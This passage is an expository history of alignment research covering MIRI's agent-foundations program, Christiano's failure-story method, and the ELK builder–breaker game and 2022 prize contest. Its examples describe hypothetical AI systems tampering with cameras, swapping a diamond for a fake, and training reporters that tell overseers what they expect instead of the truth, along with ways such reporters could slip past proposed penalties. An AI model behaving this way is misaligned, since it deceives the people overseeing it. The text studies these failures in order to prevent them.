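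MIRI's own plans partly support Christiano's claim that the theory would help mainly if developers gave up large-scale machine learning. In 2018, MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed to be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. Soares expected an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems to be too opaque to align in practice. But he also wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. Neither he nor Christiano could point to a case where this had happened.

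One can also accept deconfusion as a method without accepting MIRI's choice of topics. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi argued that deconfusion is useful for prosaic alignment too. His examples include a story by Christiano about how alignment might fail, which makes a vague worry definite enough to discuss. He did not count iterated amplification as deconfusion, because it is a proposed solution. On this view, researchers working on ordinary neural networks may still need to stop and clarify a concept, but they do not need a complete theory of agents before starting.

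### What became of the program

Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling-agents problem while working on something else, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". By then, MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it feared that a better understanding of optimisation would help people build more powerful AI. Soares also said researchers thought more freely when they did not have to judge in advance whether an idea was safe to publish. The policy made it hard for outsiders to tell how well the new engineering-heavy work was going.

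MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and to turn towards communications and governance in 2023. In June 2024 it parted ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI called the team's work stellar but no longer expected significant results in the time available. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process had taken up much of his research time that year.

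MIRI's stated reason was a judgement about time, not a finding that the theory was wrong. In a comment on MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), one employee gave a personal view that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That influence is an achievement for a program meant to reduce confusion, but it is less than MIRI hoped for in 2018, when it thought it might resolve enough of the confusion and pass its understanding on to developers before anyone built AGI.

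The research continues elsewhere on a smaller scale. Researchers had often asserted informally that AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo and Marcus Hutter, AIXI's inventor, of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, set out to state the failures precisely and prove that they occur. They concentrated on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations, as Emmy would have to. Their work makes the field's criticism of its best model more rigorous, but it does not supply the missing theory of embedded agents.

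Demski now works independently. In 2026 he was mentoring newcomers to agent foundations through MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. He has also tried to combine MIRI's way of working with Christiano's. His recent research is about trust, especially when people can justifiably trust an AI.

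## Searching for training schemes with no known way to fail

Christiano proposes a scheme for training AI safely, looks for a way it could go wrong, and uses what he finds to design the next one. He does not wait for a theory of agents before he starts. He described this method in a March 2021 essay. The method is meant to prevent egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its operators and resists their attempts to correct it.

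Most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what kinds of mechanism neural networks learn and how these change as the networks grow. Christiano wanted a scheme that would work however those facts turned out, which he calls solving the problem in the worst case. A scheme meets this standard if nobody can tell a plausible story, consistent with what people know about the world, in which it leads to egregious misalignment or an uncompetitive AI. Such a "failure story" does not have to be likely.

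### How the loop works

The search starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a simple training scheme that could well produce a powerful AI but gives no assurance that the AI would be safe. The benchmark is also what an aligned scheme has to match. Christiano then tells a story about how the benchmark could fail. The first version may be no more than "the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", so he adds details about what kind of model the training found, why that model did well on the training data and why it later harms people. If the details contradict each other, he backtracks. If he becomes convinced that the rest can be filled in consistently, he counts the story as plausible and looks for a repair or a different scheme.

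When every scheme Christiano can think of fails, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, such as the strategy-stealing assumption, and discard the failure stories that violate it. A commenter on the essay thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to do this. The commenter would also assume that certain dangerous errors are very improbable, and use experiments to make that assumption credible. This is a reasonable way to reduce risk, but it gives up much of the worst-case aim, because many failure stories depend on something improbable.

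Another commenter noticed that programming-language researchers use a similar loop to write software automatically. The claim to establish has the form

∃x ∀y: Safe(x, y)

or in words, there is a scheme x that is safe in every plausible world y. Considering all schemes and all worlds at once is hard. The loop instead keeps a short list of worlds that broke earlier schemes. The researcher finds a scheme that is safe in every world on the list, then searches for a new world in which that scheme fails, and adds this world to the list. Each step asks a simpler question than the original one. A computer that writes software this way can stop when it has proved that no counterexample exists, but Christiano can only stop when he has failed to find one.

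Christiano counts two outcomes as success. The better one is a scheme that is precise enough to turn into code and that nobody can tell a story about failing. Developers should then build it and test it in practice. The other is a general account of why alignment is impossible in some hard case, which he would reach by combining the stories of how particular schemes fail. Researchers could learn from it which extra assumptions about the world any working approach must make.

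### Human feedback

Christiano's first example is an AI that watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. When in use, the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

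In the failure story, the predictive model becomes better at predicting the world than the people who rate the videos. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model predicts but people can't see. The AI can use that influence to tamper with the cameras and stage a scene that looks better than anything it could really bring about. The search picks the plan whose video people would rate highest, so it finds one of these, even if nobody gave the AI a goal of deceiving anyone.

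One reader retold the story with people in the role of the AI. Some dim goblins build a machine as intelligent as a human and want it to assemble furniture. They score each predicted video by how much finished furniture it shows. The machine finds that it can switch off its cameras, drag in furniture from the office next door and switch them on again. The goblins believe that it creates furniture by magic. They are puzzled that furniture keeps vanishing from the office, but they keep replacing it, so the trick still works.

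Christiano did not know whether or when real systems would do this. He thought it was pretty likely to happen eventually, but that it might take a long time. He looked for a better scheme anyway, because he could find no contradiction in the story.

### Iterated amplification and inaccessible information

The obvious fix is to give the people who judge the videos AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan the judges would have missed. Christiano designed iterated amplification to supply such assistants. In a related scheme, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's tricks. If the assistants have learned everything that the predictive model has learned, the staged scene no longer fools the judges.

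This whole family of schemes could fail because of inaccessible information, which a model has learned and uses but which people cannot reliably get it to report, because they cannot check its answers. Shah's summary of the essay gives an example. An AI might learn a foreign language just by studying a large amount of text in it, and then seek power whenever it works in that language. If nobody on the overseer's team knows the language, the team may not notice, however well it divides up its questions.

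The team cannot repeat the learning itself, because that would take far more computation than the finished AI can do while it answers a question. Training searches through an enormous number of possible models of the world and keeps one that fits the data. Suppose a conclusion rests on a comparison between summary statistics from the two halves of a vast dataset. An assistant would need those summaries to justify the conclusion, but they are too large for the network to have memorised and too laborious for it to work out again on the spot. Christiano saw no way to break the original search into pieces that an assistant or a debater could handle. The overseer is therefore left with a conclusion it cannot check, which amplification was supposed to prevent.

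This story assumes the team can reason very well, unlike the 2018 objection about people who each work for only a short time. But reasoning cannot replace what a network learns from data.

### Imitative generalization

Christiano's next scheme, imitative generalization, changes what the training looks for. In ordinary training, the search produces a network that predicts the data in whatever way it can. Here the search is for background knowledge, z, that would allow people to predict the data themselves. For the foreign language, z might be a dictionary and a grammar. Given examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the scheme looks for the z that maximises

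log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to the right answer after reading the notes. Developers then train a model to imitate how people with the notes would judge new cases. For large problems, nobody could read all of z, so amplified teams would have to judge the cases.

An example with invented numbers shows what the first term does. Suppose that in 1,000 training photographs of dogs, the huskies all happen to be standing on snow. One set of notes describes a husky's ears and coat, and another contains only the rule that dogs on snow are huskies. Readers of either set give the right answer a probability of 0.95 each time, so both sets score 1,000 × ln(0.95) ≈ −51.3 on the data. If people give the notes about ears a prior probability of one in a thousand and the notes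 about snow one in a million, adding the logs of these priors gives totals of −58.2 and −65.1, so the notes about ears score higher. In an ordinary network, built-in tendencies that nobody selected would determine which explanation it learned. But if readers of the notes about snow gave the right answer a probability of 0.96 for each photograph, the total for those notes would rise to −54.6, and they would score higher instead.

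The failure story for imitative generalization depends on this pressure to predict. Suppose the best notes for predicting a set of camera images are a low-level description of the physical world and a short rule for turning it into pixels. People can follow the notes and predict the images very well, but the notes contain nothing about how the low-level facts relate to the things people care about, such as whether anyone in the picture is hurt. A plan could then lead to disaster outside the camera's view, and people with the notes would not know.

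A reader pointed out that the operators should be able to notice when the notes don't let them predict what matters, and could then send the AI back to search for better ones. They would be in danger only if they chose plans using notes they knew were inadequate, so the story as told does not coherently explain how people are deceived.

Operators who reject every set of notes that doesn't mention human concerns have to find notes that do more than predict the data. A rival who drops that requirement gets equally good predictions with less work, so the safe system is uncompetitive, which also counts as a failure. Ben Pace, who recommended the essay on the forum LessWrong, summarised the third example as ending in an argument that the scheme is uncompetitive. He thought Christiano's later proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has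 learned, were the next step.

Another commenter attempted a more general story, which would apply to any competitive scheme that uses helper models. A helper must be capable enough to be useful and simple enough for researchers to tell if it is egregiously misaligned, and perhaps no model is both. The commenter argued that evolution seems to have produced no creature that would meet both conditions on the path from the first mammal to humans. The first mammal was simple enough, and humans may be capable enough. As the commenter acknowledged, the analogy is loose because evolution was not selecting for such a creature. But nobody knows how to direct a search for trained models towards one that meets both conditions either. If the story is right, it also defeats the inductive argument for iterated amplification, which needs a trustworthy helper at every stage.

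### Why a harder target might be easier to work on

Working in every plausible case is a much higher standard than usually working, and Christiano accepted that it might be impossible to meet. He still thought it could make the research easier. A researcher can think of one way for a scheme to fail much faster than anyone can find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use simple or extreme cases, which are easier to reason about, because the scheme is supposed to work in those too. The resulting scheme would also be more likely to suit future AI, whose design nobody knows, because the researcher would have considered so many possibilities.

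One reader agreed only with the last of these reasons. The reader argued that one story of how a scheme could fail is enough to refute it, but accepting it requires ruling out all such stories, which presumably requires understanding how the scheme behaves. The reader also worried that solutions might work in toy cases but fail in realistic ones. Christiano answered that researchers were a long way from a scheme that passed even the toy cases, so they could move quickly for a while. He did not know how close such a scheme would be to working in reality, though he suspected it would have the right basic shape.

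Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a scheme for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. Such a scheme could still be unsafe, because it might fail in a way nobody has thought of. The odds were good enough to make him "very excited to gamble on it", especially because a failed search would probably turn up simple situations in which egregious misalignment looks unavoidable.

The estimate depends on a belief that most theoretical problems are either solvable or impossible for a good reason. Computer science has many examples of both. Fast algorithms can find the shortest route through a road network, and Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If alignment is like this, a determined search should end in one of Christiano's two successes. A reader compared his method with advice from Nancy Lynch, who studies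 distributed computing. She recommends alternating between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, because someone trying to prove a task impossible may find that it is possible.

The belief is most plausible for problems that theorists chose to work on. Christiano remarked that academics typically pick problems for their tractability, which makes clean answers look more common than they are. Alignment was not picked for its tractability, so it could have neither a general solution nor a clean obstacle, as Dai suspected in 2017. The loop would then produce repairs and new failure stories indefinitely.

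### What counts as a plausible story

Shah liked the method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was good enough to make him look for a different scheme. People had been raising the translation problem against iterated amplification since about 2016, and the later argument about inaccessible information seemed to Shah to state much the same objection more clearly, so he wanted to know what had changed.

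Christiano answered that his bar was low, since he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He did not think iterated amplification had ever been free of such stories. In 2016 he had hoped that the learning could happen inside the tree of helpers, and until the middle of 2017 he thought that something like the original scheme might work without too many big changes. His views then changed slowly, partly because he had moved to applied work. By early 2018, around the time of his exchange with Yudkowsky, he believed the scheme needed more fundamental ingredients. He saw no clear line between making big changes to a scheme and replacing it.

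Shah then offered a failure story that seemed to apply to every training scheme. Developers design a training method but fail to consider some circumstance, C. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in C, and then C happens. No overseer can think of everything, so this is always possible, and the loop could never end.

Christiano accepted this as a starting point but wanted to know why the failure would kill people, since most errors do not. He would first describe the kind of model training had found. Then he would try to refute the story, for instance by showing that some other model does better on the training data or is easier for gradient descent to find. If the story survived, he would add more detail. He could not specify all of a model's billion parameters, so after a limited number of attempts he would have to admit that the story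 seemed plausible enough.

This decision takes judgement, so two competent people could run the same research loop and disagree about whether a scheme had failed. Shah concluded that he could not apply the method himself, though he did not think that made it a bad method. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a later guide, says that Christiano's account of the loop is high-level and lacks detail about the steps.

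Christiano conceded that his failure stories are less precise than the hard cases of ordinary theoretical computer science. A theorist trying to break an algorithm may start with a vague idea, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by only two links, but can list every point and link if anyone doubts the example. Nobody can specify a whole world that way. But theorists rarely write out the full network either, and some of Christiano's stories can be made exact where it matters. In one kind, the model reaches its conclusions by logical deduction, and he can state the formal language it uses and the order in which it searches for proofs.

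### Flawed security proofs in cryptography

Christiano also compared his method with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers started with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions of security. Dai, whom cryptography had made much more pessimistic about alignment, asked why the comparison did not have the same effect on Christiano. Dai pointed to systems that attackers had broken despite their proofs of security, and argued that if experts make such mistakes in a mature and mathematical field, they will probably make them about AI too.

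Christiano was not sure why he and Dai reacted so differently. In his experience, theorists can easily describe possible attacks on a practical system, and the attacks go unaddressed mostly because people do not care enough about security. He expected that someone with a background in theory could quickly find an attack on almost any system with a supposed security proof that the proof did not rule out. He proposed SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that specialists already knew of an important weakness in its security proof, and that if they did not, an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. He added that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

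If he is right, the record in cryptography partly supports his method, because a determined search for failure stories would have found the gaps the proofs left open. The record is less reassuring about the subtle errors Dai had in mind. Christiano also questioned the analogy, because a cryptographer has to keep out an attacker who already exists, whereas alignment seems to be more about not creating one. He was unsure whether the two problems work the same way. Avoiding creating an attacker may well be easier, but a training scheme with one overlooked flaw could still produce an adversary more capable than the people who analysed it.

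### Whether deception is a strange failure or the default

In the first version of the essay, Christiano called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. Yudkowsky found this description bizarre, since he and Christiano agreed that optimising hard for almost any goal leads to such misalignment by default. He feared that newcomers would think an AI needed unusual extra code to become deceptive, when training a giant model to please human raters would be enough. He also thought Christiano was assuming technology that nobody could yet describe concretely enough for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to start coding it.

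Christiano changed the wording because another reader had also found it confusing, but he defended the idea with an example from software. Suppose that unpacking a malicious file makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. This may well happen without careful countermeasures, but it is a strange and extreme thing for an unpacking program to do, and a programmer who writes the code properly should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about data compression. A designer can hope to rule out a failure so different from what they want, even in the worst case. Christiano agreed that such a failure was still not easy to avoid.

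A third participant compared AI to bridges, arguing that most physically possible bridges would collapse at once, yet one could make money betting that real bridges will stand. Yudkowsky replied that somebody knows how to design a bridge that stays up, but nobody can yet do the same for AI. His reply counters complacency about current methods, but it does not refute Christiano's intuition that a solution exists, because that intuition concerns schemes nobody has found yet.

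In the same exchange, Christiano attributed only part of his optimism to his research program. He thought the prospect of new alignment methods might remove 25–50% of the total risk from misalignment. His disagreement with Yudkowsky about the odds of success came more from his belief that developers could muddle through until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. In Filan and Christiano (2021), an interview from that December, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation. If people failed completely, he expected the loss to be close to 100%.

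### From naive alignment to security mindset

One commenter placed Christiano's method on a scale of how much assurance a researcher demands before accepting a scheme:

1. Naive alignment: someone can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: people have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure does not seem the most likely result.
3. Worst-case alignment: people have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible way it could fail.
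4. Ordinary paranoia: they cannot think of any logically and physically possible way.
5. Security mindset: they also have an explicit argument that the scheme will not fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first level and the better ones at the second, put Christiano at the third, and guessed that MIRI advocates the fifth. Christiano did not see much difference between the third and fourth. In his view, the most plausible remaining failure story should become less plausible as the search goes on, until it is obviously absurd, and there is no need to say exactly where one level ends. He regarded the fifth as a later stopping point for the same method. Once researchers have searched for a while without finding a failure story, they can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that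 there cannot be one.

That partly answers the demand in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* for a principled reason to trust a scheme. Christiano would also look for such a reason, but at the end of the search, when he has a definite scheme to reason about, whereas MIRI wanted to start from the principles.

Dai asked what else Christiano would want before anyone let such a scheme produce a superintelligence. Christiano said he would want a lot more work before using it anywhere a failure could be catastrophic. He said researchers should prove whatever key properties they can and work out how the system could fail if one of their main claims was wrong. They should also test it on inputs chosen to break it, and deliberately train it as badly as possible while still meeting the conditions that the safety argument depends on.

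## How the builder–breaker method took shape

In his March 2021 essay, Christiano described switching between inventing training schemes and inventing stories about how they fail. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the same method as a game and introduced the names "builder" and "breaker" for its two players. The builder proposes a way to train an AI, and the breaker describes a case where it goes wrong. The same researcher can play both parts.

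### Computer science and the dispute with MIRI

Taylor's 2017 list of intuitions already describes Christiano as alternating between obvious solutions and reasons why a whole class of solutions won't work. One such reason she gives concerns a program that learns to predict one quantity from another. Statisticians can guarantee that the program will do well on new cases from the same source as the training cases, but not on recognisably different ones, because two programs can agree on every training case and disagree completely on other cases.

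By 2018 Christiano was looking for other people to play the breaker. Yudkowsky reported that Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that a system like iterated amplification could not get past. Yudkowsky answered with the puzzle about Hessian-free optimisation. Christiano's contest that spring also paid people for objections.

Theoretical computer scientists had been working this way for decades. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) describes her work with colleagues on n programs that take turns with a resource, such as a printer, and coordinate through a single shared variable. They had proved, under a technical assumption, that the variable needs at least n/2 possible values to ensure that no program waits forever. They tried to raise this lower bound to n, since fair turn-taking seemed to require a separate value for each waiting program.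 Every attempt failed, but the reasons for the failures suggested what features a better algorithm would need. They found an algorithm with those features that used only about n/2 values, or roughly 50 for 100 programs. Lynch wrote that her intuitions about which way a result would go had been wrong about half the time.

Christiano and his colleagues wanted their game to do the job that proof does in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones. But their builder wins as soon as the breaker runs out of ideas, whereas a game like Lynch's ends with a theorem or an algorithm that others can check.

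The dispute with MIRI probably influenced the game's content more than its procedure. Christiano and colleagues call their method "related" to one that Yudkowsky described in a 2015 essay on foreseeable difficulties. They say they care more about the day-to-day process of research than he did, are more open to strange counterexamples, and do not claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. They give MIRI much more credit for the problem they chose than for the method. MIRI's researchers had long been interested in ontology identification, which means working out how an AI's concepts correspond to people's. Yudkowsky had also described essentially the same counterexample that is central to the game.

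### The diamond and the two reporters

The game concerns a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. People cannot operate the machines well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI does it. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. As in the human-feedback example from Christiano's essay, the AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly, so it may choose to replace the diamond with a fake.

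More cameras might help, but a clever enough plan could defeat them too. Christiano and his colleagues would rather ask the AI what it knows. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a fake, it must somehow have represented the theft. Developers add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training this reporter to answer honestly.

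The builder first suggests training the reporter on easy cases. In these, a weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering it attempts is so clumsy that people can tell what happened and label the right answers. The builder hopes the reporter will stay honest in hard cases, because translating what the predictor already knows seems the most natural way to answer.

As a test case, the breaker supposes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The builder wants a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into human terms. The breaker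 proposes a *human simulator*, which looks only at the actions and the video and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? Direct translator | Is the diamond there? Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

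Only cases like the first three appear in training, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistakes. This is Taylor's point about unfamiliar cases in a more dangerous setting. The breaker wins the round without showing that training would produce the human simulator, because nobody has given a good reason why it wouldn't.

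Although real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, Christiano and his colleagues argue that a network might do so some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy systems but fail on this simple one. As in Christiano's earlier failure stories, the breaker can leave most details vague but must fill them in if the builder asks.

The breaker's counterexample must also show the model giving a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, while knowing that the answer is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair counterexample, but replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not, because people might disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

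### Better training data

The builder's next proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

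The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more careful observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels throughout training. But if the vault's AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, even the most careful observer will miss it.

The builder then brings in AI assistants to extend what people know, using amplification or debate. Christiano and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants are honest. Even so, the breaker can argue that acquiring knowledge through science may take more resources than acquiring it through gradient descent. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. A competitive scheme can't spend the resources needed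 for all these explanations, so the builder faces inaccessible information again, as iterated amplification did in Christiano's essay. The builder's next suggestion, imitative generalization, also fails much as it did in that essay, because the notes that best predict the video may not mention diamonds or robbers at all.

### Penalties for dishonest reporters

If better data cannot separate the two reporters, the builder can look inside them. Training normally chooses the reporter that makes the fewest errors. The builder now changes the rule so that it minimises

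errors + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder therefore needs a property that the human simulator has more of.

A complexity penalty is an obvious candidate. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, whereas a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. The breaker points out that the human model has a fixed size, while the translator may get longer as the predictor's model becomes less like a human's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10 million parameters to specify. The translator might take 1 million if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, 5 million if it uses molecules and 30 million if it uses physical fields. The penalty would favour the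 honest translator in the first two cases and the dishonest simulator in the third, so it could stop working just as the AI's model goes beyond human understanding.

The builder could penalise computing time instead. The human simulator must reason through a person's beliefs to answer even a simple question, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The breaker replies that looking things up may also be slow in a predictor with ten trillion variables. The builder could try to make the human simulator's job harder by adding training questions that require difficult reasoning. But the extremely hard questions that come to mind, such as cracking a cipher, would defeat the direct translator too. Christiano and his colleagues did not consider this round settled, because somebody might find a set of questions that is hard only for the human simulator.

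A more ingenious proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen tears. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happened, but the human simulator has to wait for the end of the video, because the tear determines what people will believe. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for all the computation that has to happen before it can answer.

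The breaker's counterexample is a more cautious thief, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the diamond will stay. A dishonest reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show that *either* the diamond will stay *or* people will think it has stayed. An honest reporter has to keep going until it can determine whether the thief steals the diamond, so the penalty now favours the dishonest one.

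The builder next proposes penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and produces gibberish with a different one, whereas a human simulator needs only the video and works with almost any predictor. The breaker responds with a human simulator that briefly checks which predictor it is attached to and outputs nonsense if the predictor is unfamiliar.

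The other idea is to compare answers across cases. If two plans are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, people have reason to suspect that it is a human simulator. The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that works out which answers would look consistent. Christiano and his colleagues thought this reply was "very far from watertight", because keeping the story consistent might take more work than telling the truth.

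No proposal won outright, but Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Several techniques seemed to deal with the simplest version of the human simulator, so he and his colleagues were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

They also considered what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter will probably say what a person would have said, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees. This is sensible engineering, but it drops the requirement that a scheme work in every plausible case.

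### The 2022 prize contest

In early 2022 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited the public to play the builder. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry that survived every counterexample on a published list earned $5,000, even if the breaker could defeat it with a new one. An especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. The organisers warned entrants that the breaker would usually assume a model gets very good at whatever its training rewards. They doubted that better data alone would be enough and recommended proposals that "open up the black box".

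The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to 8 of the 25 people who had entered by mid-January. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. None won the top prize, but 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

One family of entries used continuity. Suppose a thief raises the fake screen faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames of video and nobody watching can see it happen. A direct translator gives almost the same answers just before and just after that point, while a human simulator abruptly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. The builder could therefore penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The breaker answered that the predictor might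 store its beliefs as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly.

Other entrants compared two worlds that look the same on camera, one with the real diamond and one with a fake. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so these entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

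The contest advanced work on ELK less than its size suggests. The entries impressed the organisers and taught them some new tricks and counterexamples, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered. After about nine months' work on ELK, Xu thought the team had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick but had not found a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about a third.

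The judging also relied on discretion, and the organisers admitted to many fuzzy judgement calls and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. When one entrant insisted that the published counterexample did not apply to his scheme, an organiser replied that he might have misunderstood the scheme and asked for pseudocode. Such exchanges are part of the method, but this one means that some counterexamples may have defeated only the judges' interpretation of an entry.

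A critic objected that the worst-case rule excluded the most promising solutions. Training data never fully determine what a model has learned, so any solution must assume something about the model's structure, but the contest ruled out schemes that work only for some structures. Xu did not expect to relax the problem until a counterexample gave a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. Christiano's method allows extra assumptions, so the disagreement is mainly about how long to search before making them.

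The contest made this kind of research easier to try. An earlier contest, in 2018, had paid people to criticise a large and changing program, which they first had to understand. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the ELK contest because it asked for a single "move and counter-move", gave several examples and welcomed naive questions. One participant later recalled that there were weekend retreats devoted to ELK and that many junior researchers used it to find out whether theoretical work suited them, but was unsure how much it had changed the field.

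### Demski's attempt to unite the programs

Christiano and his colleagues chose not to try to clarify "agency", choose a decision theory or find milder forms of optimisation. They expected some of these problems to come up during work on ELK, but thought it much harder to solve a problem, or even say what a solution should do, before they needed the solution in a concrete situation.

Abram Demski, then still at MIRI, thought people could use the builder–breaker game to tell when a word needed defining. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), he argued that people who play it on the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe keep running into the same words, such as "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs". When they are too confused about a word to judge a plan, someone has to define it. In this picture, Christiano's approach supplies the plans and objections, and MIRI's deconfusion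 work supplies the definitions that let the game continue. Demski warned against taking this as a description of the real Christiano or the real MIRI.

In his account, the game naturally starts with informal plans and objections and becomes more formal. If a breaker can find only a minor technical fault, the plan is probably plausible on its own terms and needs more detail. He saw the players as cooperating, since both want to know which plans are sound and each guards against a different kind of mistake. A breaker should therefore look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible.

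Demski wanted researchers to play the builder–breaker game on the whole problem before choosing a part of it. The field has a list of established subproblems, such as reward hacking and inner alignment (making sure that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for), but no plan that combines their solutions. Someone who solves one of them from first principles may therefore produce a solution that doesn't fit into any larger plan. ELK addressed a narrower problem, but Christiano and his colleagues had sketched a larger plan for it to fit into.

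Lynch offers a precedent for the move from informal to formal. Researchers had published a series of algorithms for sharing a resource, such as a printer, but had no formal model or exact statement of the problem. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard then set out to prove that two programs can't take turns fairly using a shared variable with only two values. The result was simple, but first they had to define what it means for a system to keep making progress, and who controls each action. Lynch found that researchers usually need several attempts at such definitions. For example, if they require that every program eventually gets the printer but forget to require that the others give it back, the task is impossible simply because one program can keep the printer forever.

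ELK partly supports Demski's view. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knowledge" and said they didn't need one yet, because in all their counterexamples the model clearly knew the right answer. But the approach that excited them most, though they called it vague, was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. To reward only the first kind of consistency, they would have to say what a "reason" is. They expected to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years, but thought that having two specific reporters to tell apart gave them a new way to approach those problems. ARC's later research on explaining neural networks grew out of this problem. The game had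 led to a concept that needed defining, as Demski would expect, but the concept was explanation rather than agency or decision theory.

### Probabilities and security mindset

The ELK game allows even very unlikely counterexamples. Demski described a version in which the builder argues only that a plan will probably work. Suppose part of the argument assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker objects that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore the objection. The breaker may still win with an unlikely counterexample if it suggests many others whose combined probability is too high to dismiss.

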